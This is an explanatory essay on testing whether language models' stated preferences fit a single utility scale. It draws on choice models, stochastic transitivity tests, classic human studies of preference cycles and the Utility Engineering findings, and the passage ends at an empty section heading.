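# When One Preference Scale Does Not Fit an AI Model: Tests and What They Show

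## What it means for preferences to lie on one scale

Chat assistants run on language models, which are AI systems that write text, and they will usually answer when asked which of two things they would rather see happen. Researchers have asked many models such questions, often thousands of times each. They then tend to summarize the answers by giving each option a number. An option is anything the model has to compare or rate, such as an outcome, a task or a short moral story. The list of numbers is called a preference scale, or a utility. It should explain the model's choices, meaning that when two options are compared, the model should choose the one with the higher number more often.

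A researcher can use such a scale to look for values that a model's developers never intended, or to check whether two models have the same preferences. Decisions about the treatment of models depend on similar measurements. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) points to a November 2025 commitment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to question each model before retiring it and publish the answers. But one number per option may not be enough to describe a model's preferences. Its choices may be circular, or two ways of asking may yield different orders, and the fitting software returns a list of numbers in either case.

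### How researchers collect the answers

Researchers usually elicit preferences with a forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, ask which it would prefer, and allow only a letter in reply. The options range from receiving a kayak to a ten per cent fall in global poverty. In most of their experiments they put each prompt to the model ten times, and they also swap the order of the two options. This gives a rate for each pair, the share of answers in which the model chose one option over the other.

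A rating concerns one option at a time. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models the statements from 45 human psychological questionnaires, one statement per request, and asked for a single whole number each time. Ratings can show whether someone likes an option at all, which paired choices cannot. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can make exactly the same paired choices although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. But a single set of ratings can never form a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because any list of numbers already has an order. A researcher who collects only ratings has therefore already assumed that the preferences lie on one scale.

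Both instruments record what a model writes when its answer has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, add a consequence by requiring the model to name one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then carry it out. (They cut the longest replies short to save money, but the model has no information about this when it chooses.) Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, use a test that is even less like a questionnaire. They tell a model that if its essay or translation wins a competition, a sponsor will fund some outcome. Blind judges then compare the model's work for outcomes it ranks high with its work for outcomes it ranks low.

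Hung's study also uses some less familiar instruments. In an intensity ramp, the model collects points, but one option also carries a stated penalty, and the researcher looks for the level of penalty at which the model stops taking the points. In another instrument, the researcher asks the model directly how much of one outcome it would trade for another. In a third, the researcher asks it to predict a choice it is about to make.

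### Why the same question gets different answers

Some of the variation comes from how models generate text. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this procedure is equivalent to adding random noise to every score and picking the token with the highest total, where temperature sets the size of the noise. At temperatures near zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, while at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

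The proof applies to one fixed prompt, so it does not show that every language model has a built-in preference scale. A question about A and B and a question about B and C are different prompts, each with its own scores, and nothing in the architecture forces B's scores in the two prompts to be consistent. Even for the same pair, the scores can change if the question is reworded or the options are swapped.

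The order of the options matters most when a model values them about equally. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would prefer 3,000 dollars or a car, and it answered "A", the first option, in both orders. When they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, it chose the money in both orders, and at 1,000 dollars it chose the car in both. They conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie, so they average over the two orders, which turns such a pair into an even split. In support, they find that scales fitted to the averaged data predict unseen choices better. Wang and colleagues instead add a term for position to the fitted model. Both methods remove the effect of position, which is reasonable for the car and the money but assumes that this effect is not part of the preference.

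### From choice rates to scores

To get from rates to a scale, a researcher needs a theory of how scores produce choices. In a random utility model, each option $i$ has a fixed score $u_i$, every choice adds a random noise term $\varepsilon_i$ to it, and the option with the higher total wins:

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i \text{ beats } j \text{ when } U_i > U_j.$$

The choice of noise gives the two models that dominate this field. In the Bradley-Terry model the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

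$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a rate of one half, and a lead of one unit gives about 73 per cent. A Thurstonian model uses normally distributed noise instead. Mazeika and colleagues use a version in which every option has its own mean $\mu$ and its own variance $\sigma^2$, with independent noise across options, so that

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

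where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The mean is the option's place on the scale. The variance lets some options draw more erratic answers than others.

In an example from Cattelan, researchers asked 303 students in Vienna to compare every pair of six universities and say which they would rather visit for a semester. A Thurstonian model with equal variances gives London a score of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, with Stockholm fixed at zero. The difference of 0.421 implies that students should choose London over Paris 66 per cent of the time. In the data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided students evenly also gives London 66 per cent, so the residual, the gap between the observed answer and the model's prediction, is almost zero for this pair. Stockholm's zero is a convention, because only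 differences between scores affect the predictions, and adding ten to every score would leave them unchanged.

### Transitivity when choices are uncertain

If a chooser always gives the same answer to a given comparison, a single scale requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the answers vary, the requirement applies to the rates of choice and has several versions, some stricter than others. Let $p_{AB}$ be the rate at which the chooser picks A over B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half.

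- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that $p_{AC}$ is also at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that $p_{AC}$ is at least as large as the larger of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$.

The Vienna students' preferences meet the weak condition but not the strong one. With the undecided split evenly, St. Gallen beats Barcelona at 51.7 per cent, Barcelona beats Milan at 54.6 per cent, and St. Gallen beats Milan at 50.8 per cent. The strong condition requires the last figure to be at least 54.6 per cent. Chance alone could easily produce this shortfall, because with 303 answers a rate near one half has a standard error of almost three percentage points.

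The form of transitivity that a random utility model must satisfy depends on its noise. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2018 paper, shows that weak transitivity follows whenever the noise terms are independent and share one distribution. Such models also satisfy strong transitivity, and Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) base a test on this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They include the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues among the models under test. But strong transitivity can fail when the options have different noise variances. Suppose A and B have means of 2 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 each, while C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Then A beats B 92 per cent of the time and B beats C 63 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 74 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity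 requires at least 92 per cent, so it fails even though each option has one fixed place on one scale. A true violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out Bradley-Terry but not necessarily a Thurstonian scale with unequal noise, while a true violation of weak transitivity rules out both.

Another, older argument is that the strong condition is too strict for any sensible chooser. Carroll and De Soete, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, imagine someone who is indifferent between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Acapulco, but who always chooses Hawaii plus one dollar over Hawaii alone. Strong transitivity then requires this person to choose Hawaii plus one dollar over Acapulco every time, which is absurd. But they think the weak condition is too lenient, since it would allow A to beat B and B to beat C 99 times in 100 while A beats C only 51 times.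 They favour a moderate version, in which $p_{AC}$ must be at least the smaller of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$.

The term "random utility" also has a broader meaning. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a general form in which the utilities of all the options may vary together from one choice to the next, and this variation is a real change in utility, not error. This form includes mixtures of orderings, in which the chooser draws one of several consistent rankings for each choice and follows it. Such a mixture can violate even weak transitivity. Rejecting a fixed score with independent noise therefore does not mean rejecting random utility in the general sense.

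### Three claims that share a name

Statements that a model's preferences are "one-dimensional" can mean three quite different things, and each of them needs its own kind of data.

**One scale orders the options for a single model.** This is the claim behind a Bradley-Terry or Thurstonian fit. A researcher can test it with choices from that model alone, provided there are enough overlapping pairs to form triangles (A against B, B against C, A against C) and enough repetitions to estimate each choice rate.

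**One score orders many models by their answers.** The models are treated like people sitting an exam. The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. The claim is that a single number per model, its level on some trait, accounts for the correlations between answers to different questions. Questioning only one model can't test this claim, however many questions it answers, because the table would have one row, and correlations can't be calculated from one row.

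The formal version of the claim rests on local independence: once the latent score is known, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. For items 1 and 2 and a latent score $\theta$,

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \theta) = P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_2 \mid \theta).$$

In a textbook example of 1,000 people, 52 per cent of those who read one journal also read a second, against 28 per cent of those who do not read the first. Among people with more education, however, 60 per cent read the second journal whether or not they read the first, and among people with less education 20 per cent do. Education therefore accounts for the whole link. If a link between items remains after the researcher has taken the latent score into account, local independence has failed. The usual sign is correlation among the residuals. *A comparison of the polytomous Rasch analysis output of RUMM2030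 and R*, a study of software for analysing questionnaires, distinguishes two sources of failure. The answer to one item may determine the answer to another, or the items may depend on more than one trait. Plisiecki and colleagues send every item in a separate request, so an earlier answer cannot influence a later one in their data. Two items with nearly the same wording could still correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait.

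**Several instruments measure the same ordering.** Testing this claim requires putting the same options to the same models through at least two instruments. Published studies rarely allow this comparison. Hung observes that earlier studies of model preferences differ in their questions, outcomes and models all at once, so when their findings disagree, no one can tell which difference is responsible. Hung's own design puts 15 outcomes to eight models through five instruments. Utilities, stopping points on a ramp and rates of exchange come in different units, so the scores have to be standardised first, and only the relative standing of the outcomes can then be compared.

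One of these claims can fail while another holds. For example, twenty models could each have a perfectly consistent ranking of government policies, with some differing mainly over taxation and others mainly over immigration. If those two differences are unconnected, each model's preferences fit on one scale, but no single score orders the models. If twenty models instead share the same cycle among three options and otherwise differ only in how cautious they are, one score orders the models very well, even though no scale fits the options for any of them.

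Two ways of measuring a model's preferences can also disagree even when each gives consistent results. A model might rank outcomes consistently in forced choices, and just as consistently but in a different order when it states exchange rates between them. Zhou and Ackerman report a disagreement of this kind between choices and effort. The scales they fitted to forced choices predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, but judges preferred the work that a model did for its high-ranked outcomes only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. This result is evidence against assuming that the forced-choice scale also describes what the model will work harder for, though the scale can still be a good summary of forced choices.

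### Caring about several things

A model's preferences can lie on one scale even if it cares about many things. People sometimes assume otherwise because they confuse attributes with latent dimensions. An attribute is a property of the options, such as the number of lives a programme saves or what it costs. A latent dimension is a score that the analyst has to introduce to account for the model's answers. One such score can be enough even when the options have a dozen attributes.

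Suppose a small rescue programme saves 60 lives for 60 million dollars, a medium one saves 80 for 90 million, and a large one saves 100 for 120 million. A chooser who values each life at 2 million dollars can score each programme by doubling the number of lives and subtracting the cost in millions. The scores are 60, 70 and 80, so this chooser prefers the large programme. A chooser who values each life at 1 million gets scores of 0, −10 and −20 and prefers the small one. Both choosers care about lives and money, and each has a single scale. In Carroll and De Soete's notation, the utility is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a weighted sum of the attributes. As long as the weights are fixed, there is a single scale however many terms the sum has. Buchanan and Foster similarly combine an investment's expected return and risk into one utility.

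Preferences can stop fitting one scale when the exchange rate between dollars and lives varies. Suppose the chooser values a life at 2 million dollars when two programmes differ little in cost, but at 1 million when their costs differ by more than 50 million. The chooser then prefers the large programme to the medium one and the medium to the small, but prefers the small to the large, because their costs differ by 60 million and the lower rate applies. No single scale can reproduce this cycle.

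A valuation that varies at random is harder to detect. If the chooser randomly applies the higher valuation of a life on 70 per cent of occasions and the lower one on the rest, whatever the pair, the larger programme wins 70 per cent of the time in all three comparisons. Weak and strong transitivity both hold. But Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce the 70 per cent for the two neighbouring pairs imply that the large programme should beat the small one 84 per cent of the time. This mismatch is the only sign of the two valuations, and a researcher who looked only for cycles would miss it.

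### Four explanations of a failure

When one scale fails, the failure has four broad explanations, and more than one may be true of the same data.

The model may have several values, in which case either it weighs attributes at shifting rates, as in the rescue example, or its answers draw on more than one ranking. Chawla and colleagues favour the second explanation. They expect several rankings because models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators who may also disagree. They are describing the model's behaviour, which looks "as if" several rankings produced it, and make no claim about its internal workings. If they are right, a small number of consistent rankings should predict new choices better than one ranking does.

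The context may have changed. A model could follow one scale in any given setting while the researcher unintentionally pools answers from several settings, such as different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The failure should then shrink when the analysis keeps the setting fixed, which is why Chawla and colleagues repeat their test within a single wording and a single order of presentation. This explanation overlaps with the previous one. If a medical setting makes a model put honesty first and a customer-service setting makes it put kindness first, either explanation could fairly describe the result.

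The failure may be a measurement artefact, a pattern created by the instrument that is not in the preferences themselves. The simplest example is a model's habit of answering "A". Researchers disagree about the direction in which forced choices distort answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites one study in which answers moved towards uniform randomness after correction for order and label effects, and another in which cultural effects grew stronger once the models could answer freely. It also cites survey research in which the format of the answer options changed the factor structure, meaning the number and make-up of the latent variables inferred from correlations among answers. An artefact should change or disappear when the instrument changes, so checking for one requires more than one instrument.

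An apparent cycle may also be sampling error, if the model's answers vary at random and there are too few of them to average out the variation. A model that tossed a fair coin for every pair would show a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options on average, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cyclic. Too little data can also hide real cycles. According to *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), tests in this area typically take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a model with only a handful of answers per pair can pass because there is too little evidence to reject transitivity.

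## Human choices among gambles: what a cycle can and cannot show

Economists and psychologists tested people for preference cycles decades before anyone tested language models, and they still disagree about how to interpret the results. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, had students choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed on three attributes. Some of the choices formed cycles. May argued that we should expect cycles, rather than dismiss them as mistakes, when people judge by numerous criteria. He also argued that no utility function, including one that only ranks the options, can describe such preferences even approximately.

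### Two rules that produce cycles

Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, gives a worked example of this argument and credits the point to May. Someone compares universities A, B and C on research, teaching and outside impact, and thinks the three criteria matter about equally. On research the order is A, B, C. On teaching it is B, C, A, and on impact it is C, A, B. In each comparison, this person prefers the university that is ahead on more criteria and, unlike a weighted sum of scores, ignores the size of each lead. A beats B on research and impact, B beats C on research and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and impact. The preferences form a cycle, although the order on each criterion is consistent.

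Under the other rule, the lexicographic semiorder, a person chooses the option that is better on the most important attribute. If the difference there is too small to matter, they decide on the next attribute. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. The employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced one otherwise. Suppose X has an IQ of 118 and six years of experience, Y has 121 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, because the scores in each pair differ by only 3 points. But Z beats X on intelligence, because their scores differ by 6.

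Tversky considers choosers who compare two options attribute by attribute, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. He proves that with three or more attributes, such a chooser is sure to be transitive only if every conversion is linear, meaning that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. The calculation then reduces to a weighted sum with fixed weights. If even one conversion is non-linear, some of the possible options form a cycle, even if the chooser ignores no information. The threshold is an extreme case of a non-linear conversion.

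### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to detect people using a semiorder. Gamble a paid 5 dollars with a chance of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so gamble e paid 4 dollars with a chance of 11/24. The cards showed the payoff as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to pick the higher payoff when two gambles were adjacent in the series and the better chance when they were far apart.

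Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose early choices leaned in the predicted direction. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and by Tversky's test the violation was significant for five. Subject 1 chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Another subject explained afterwards that he took the higher payoff when the difference between gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. When asked, he said he didn't think this might lead to intransitive choices.

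In another experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by their ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen passed a similar screening, and Tversky designed new applicants around the thresholds these students seemed to use. Choices formed a cycle in 30.7 per cent of all sets of three applicants. The semiorder predicted 30.2 per cent, and the best-fitting rates that satisfy weak transitivity predicted 19.9 per cent.

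These results do not show how common cycles are, because Tversky selected both the people and the options to test whether reliable cycles could occur at all. The results also depended on how the options were spaced. When he gave a new group of 36 students the original gambles, 13 met the screening criterion. Only 6 did so when he widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in payoff.

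### Counting circular triads

It is tempting to measure how intransitive someone is by counting cycles. The standard count comes from the statisticians Kendall and Smith. Take one choice for every pair of $n$ options, and let $s_i$ be the number of comparisons that option $i$ wins. Every transitive set of three has exactly one option that beats the other two, and option $i$ plays this part in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ sets. The remaining sets are circular triads, so their number is

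$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}.$$

Five options form ten sets of three. If each option wins two of its four comparisons, the number of circular sets is $d = 10 - 5 = 5$, the maximum for five options. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of the sets, or 2.5, would be circular on average.

The gap between these two figures shrinks as the number of options grows. Tversky gives the largest possible share of circular triads for $k$ options as $(k+1)/(4(k-2))$, which is 50 per cent for 5 options, 29 per cent for 21 and 26 per cent for 101. With many options, the count is almost the same for a chooser who is as circular as possible and one who is tossing a coin. Tversky therefore recommends using a few well-chosen options and many repetitions.

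The number of circular triads is also a poor measure of how far someone is from a consistent ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a chooser who ranks 102 options perfectly except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one circular triad if the two options are two places apart in the ranking, and 100 if they are at opposite ends.

### A cycle from three consistent rankings

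Their main objection is to inferring from a majority cycle that a person's preferences are intransitive. A doctoral student meets his advisor three times a week, and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. But she always picks the nearer place, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, so her ranking of the places by distance is different each day.

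| Where she teaches | Her ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to A | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Next to B | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Next to C | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of days | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The advisor's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though each one follows a consistent ranking. They come from a mixture of orderings in which she is equally likely to use any of the three rankings. Nurmi's university example has the same three rankings, but the chooser there consults all of them in every comparison and chooses in a cycle 100 per cent of the time. Because the advisor uses only one ranking at a time, the rates at which she makes the three choices in the cycle cannot all exceed two thirds.

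This ceiling provides a test. No row of the table has three yeses, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. Whatever the chances of the different rankings, the three rates around the circle can therefore add up to at most 2. In symbols, $p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2$. In a forced choice $p_{CA} = 1 - p_{AC}$, and substituting this gives the triangle inequality:

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1.$$

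Suppose a chooser picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 55 per cent. The majority choices agree with the ranking A, B, C, so weak transitivity holds. But if this chooser were drawing from a mixture of rankings, at most 10 per cent of the draws could put B above A, and at most 10 per cent could put C above B. At least 80 per cent would then rank A above B above C, so the chooser would have to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The triangle inequality therefore fails, since $0.9 + 0.9 - 0.55 = 1.25$, which is above the limit of 1. The advisor's rates satisfy it, since $2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1$, but they violate weak transitivity, so neither condition implies the other.

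| $p_{AB}$ | $p_{BC}$ | $p_{AC}$ | Weak transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | holds | holds |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | holds |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | holds | fails |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | fails | fails |

The top row shows what a Bradley-Terry scale predicts from two rates of 90 per cent. Any random utility model of this kind must satisfy the triangle inequality, because adding noise to the options' scores always produces a ranking.

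The two tests can give different results because they assume different sources of variation. If the chooser switches between rankings and never makes a mistake, the triangle inequality must hold but weak transitivity need not. If the chooser has one ranking and sometimes picks the wrong option by accident, weak transitivity must hold as long as each error rate is below one half, but the triangle inequality need not. Error rates of 10, 10 and 45 per cent on the three pairs would produce the 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 above. Regenwetter and colleagues find error rates close to 50 per cent an unsatisfying explanation, and it is hard to see why someone would make mistakes so much more often between A and C than on the other pairs.

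### Testing Tversky's subjects again

The same reasoning applies to longer circles. Any ranking of five gambles breaks at least one link of a five-gamble circle, so under a mixture the five rates can add up to at most 4. Subject 1's rates add up to 4.10. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.19, so chance could easily account for the excess over 4. Someone who followed the semiorder without error would have rates adding up to 5.

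Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the triangle inequalities together for each subject. Satisfying these inequalities is enough for choices to fit a mixture of rankings when there are at most five options, but larger sets must meet further conditions. Six of Tversky's eight subjects violated at least one inequality, but the result was statistically significant for only one of them. Subject 1 violated six of the inequalities, with a p-value of 0.34.

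Tversky's significance tests also had a statistical problem. When the observed rates violate a set of inequalities, the best-fitting permitted rates lie on the edge of the permitted region, so the usual chi-square distribution does not apply. Iverson and Falmagne pointed this out in 1985 and, using the correct distribution, found only one significant violation of weak transitivity among Tversky's subjects. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years and fewer than 25 of this correction.

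They then ran their own version with 18 students, without screening them, and repeated each pair 20 times. The students chose among modern equivalents of Tversky's gambles, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as coffee or film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied every inequality and only two violated them significantly, both from the same student. The number of circular triads did not single out these two data sets. They contained 29 and 46, while 12 of the data sets that passed contained more than 29.

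People can also pass a test because it is too weak to detect their violations. To check this, the researchers simulated 1,000 choosers whose true rates violated the inequalities, and the test rejected 76.6 per cent of them. This is reassuring about large violations. But they drew the simulated rates evenly from the whole region outside the inequalities, so the result is weaker evidence that the test would catch slight violations, which a noisy semiorder could easily produce.

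### What the rates leave out

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that a failure of weak transitivity does not show intransitive preferences, but argues that passing the triangle inequality does not show transitive ones either. Suppose someone answers all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they reverse every answer. They therefore choose A over B 66 per cent of the time, B over C 66 per cent and A over C 34 per cent. These rates are practically the same as the advisor's and satisfy the triangle inequality, yet the answers in every round are circular. Birnbaum concludes that researchers should analyse the pattern of answers within each round, which cannot be recovered from the overall rates. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that would allow this.

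Birnbaum also questions the assumption that repeated choices are independent. The test treats a person's 20 answers to a pair as separate draws from a fixed distribution. If they were, two rounds close together should be no more alike than two rounds far apart. Birnbaum checked this in the data from the 18 students, and for 15 of them, rounds further apart were less alike. If the draws were independent, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 0.004. People's preferences seem to drift during an experiment. Regenwetter and colleagues had placed other gambles between repetitions to make the answers independent, but the drift suggests this didn't fully work.

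Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model, in which a person has fixed preferences within a round, transitive or not, and makes independent errors in reporting them. Researchers can work out the error rate $e$ by asking the same question twice in a round, because the two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. If 18 per cent of the pairs of answers differ, the error rate is 10 per cent. They can then estimate how often people's true preferences form a cycle. In a 2007 study of 327 people choosing among gambles like Tversky's, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1 per cent had truly intransitive preferences.

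This remedy does not work for language models that receive each question in a separate request. Their answers are independent by design, so a round of answers contains no information beyond the rates. The other problem remains, since a model that switched between opposite cycles could still satisfy the triangle inequality.

### How common real cycles are

Birnbaum and the researchers he criticises both think the evidence for Tversky's cycles in human choices among gambles is thin. *Risky decision making*, a later study of transitivity, also reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But some results do support the cycles.

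One of the 18 students chose each gamble over the next in a circle of four, at rates of 80, 85, 90 and 80 per cent. These rates add up to 3.35, but a mixture allows at most 3. The whole circle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds, and Birnbaum calculates that the probability of this would be only 0.008 if the answers were independent and transitive. He adds that there are five ways to pick four of the five gambles, so the result may be due to chance. In the test by Regenwetter and colleagues, this student's p-value was 0.09.

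In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people violated weak transitivity as a simplified version of his attribute-by-attribute model predicts. These violations support the model, but a mixture of rankings could also produce them.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, report what looks like the best evidence for real cycles. They built sets of three lotteries in which the first is more likely than not to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For example, A might pay 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal chances, B 1, 6 or 8, and C 3, 5 or 7. Each pays 5 dollars on average. In independent draws, A pays more than B in five cases out of nine, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. Someone who always picks the lottery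 more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice with their lotteries, even after they considered transitive explanations that allow for random variation.

### From a cycle to the chooser's values

A majority cycle that is too large to be sampling error rules out a Bradley-Terry or Thurstonian scale, but it does not show that the chooser has conflicting values. The advisor valued only a short walk, and her rankings differed only because she started from different buildings. A researcher who knew only her choice rates might have concluded that she had three competing sets of preferences. The student needed to know where she was each time she chose in order to find out what she cared about.

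Rates around a circle that add up to clearly more than the mixture limit are stronger evidence, because no set of consistent rankings can produce them. Unless the chooser makes very uneven errors, the cycle must come from how the chooser compares the options, but different ways of comparing can produce the same cycle. Birnbaum doubts that Tversky's subjects used a semiorder, because people violate one of its other predictions. He reports that about 95 per cent of people prefer a gamble paying 4.25 dollars with a 5 per cent chance and 3.25 otherwise to one paying 7.25 with a 5 per cent chance and 1.25 otherwise. When the chance of the larger prize rises to 95 per cent in both gambles, only 7 per cent still choose the first. A semiorder compares the gambles one attribute at a time, and the chance is the same for both gambles in each pair, so raising it should make no difference. He suspects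 that any small violations of transitivity come from a visual illusion in which two nearly equal discs look identical. If so, the cycle would come from eyesight and the design of the cards.

The standard argument that a real cycle is a fault is the money pump. A person who has X, but prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps has X again and less money. Tversky gives this argument but doubts that his subjects were irrational. Comparing gambles attribute by attribute saves effort and usually gives a good answer, and he had designed his gambles to exploit that shortcut. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) goes further and argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

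Tversky also describes a car buyer who starts with the basic model at 2,089 dollars and adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and so on, because each costs little compared with the car. When the price reaches 2,593 dollars, the buyer looks at the total and would rather have the basic model. This cycle arises in the same way as the one among the rescue programmes, because money counts for less when the price difference is small.

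## The Utility Engineering study: evidence that one scale fits

Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest case that one scale can describe a language model's preferences. Their paper, *Utility Engineering*, first appeared in February 2025, and they presented a later version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They found that the choices of capable models rarely form cycles and that a fitted scale predicts most choices that were not used to fit it. They also conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but a good fit alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

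### From 500 outcomes to one scale

The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a horse" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They collected 20 answers per pair and kept the wording of the question fixed. They fitted each scale using only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, about 7 per cent, so each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs on average.

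They used the model's earlier answers to choose later pairs, because most random pairs are uninformative. Almost any model will prefer the horse to the asteroid, so asking reveals little about where either belongs on the scale. Their software starts with a few random pairs for each outcome and fits a rough scale. It then selects new pairs whose outcomes have close scores and few comparisons so far, asks the model about up to 500 of them, refits the scale and repeats the process.

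The fit gives every outcome a mean and a variance, 1,000 numbers in all. Suppose the current estimates are a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36 for a fall in poverty, and a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.28 for a kayak. The means differ by 0.8, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8, so the Thurstonian formula predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty $\Phi(1)$, or 84 per cent, of the time. If the model chose it in 18 of 20 answers, or 90 per cent, the software moves the means apart or shrinks the variances, as far as the other comparisons allow.

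The researchers tested the scale on randomly drawn pairs that they had held out of the fit. A prediction counts as correct if the model chose the outcome with the higher mean more often. The variances do not affect this score, because the means alone determine whether the predicted rate is above or below 50 per cent. Held-out accuracy therefore tests the order of the outcomes, not the predicted rates.

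### Cycles, accuracy and model size

For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a scale to answers generated by coin tosses.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Probability of a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Confidence is the share of a pair's answers that went to the more popular outcome. It usually exceeds 50 per cent even if the answers are random, because 20 random answers seldom split 10 to 10.

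The paper gives the cycle rates as logarithms, −1.61 and −0.484, which convert to the percentages in the table. The text gives a probability below 1 per cent for the largest models, but GPT-4o's figure is higher. With 500 options, at most about 25 per cent of all sets of three can be circular, so the 33 per cent figure for random answers must reflect a different way of counting, perhaps in how the researchers sampled the sets or treated ties. These discrepancies don't change the main finding, because GPT-4o's rate is far below the random rate on the same measure.

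Held-out accuracy rises with what the researchers call scale, which they measure by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rather than by its number of parameters. Across models, MMLU score has a correlation of 0.76 with held-out accuracy and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle probability. These correlations suggest that more capable models have more orderly preferences. The question format may also be part of why weaker models' scales fit badly, because these models more often answer "A" or "B" out of habit, and averaging turns those answers into even splits.

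The researchers varied the question's wording only in separate checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the question into six other languages, rephrased it, added typos, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after long software-engineering logs. The outcomes' mean scores correlated strongly across these versions.

### Why distant outcomes are easy to predict

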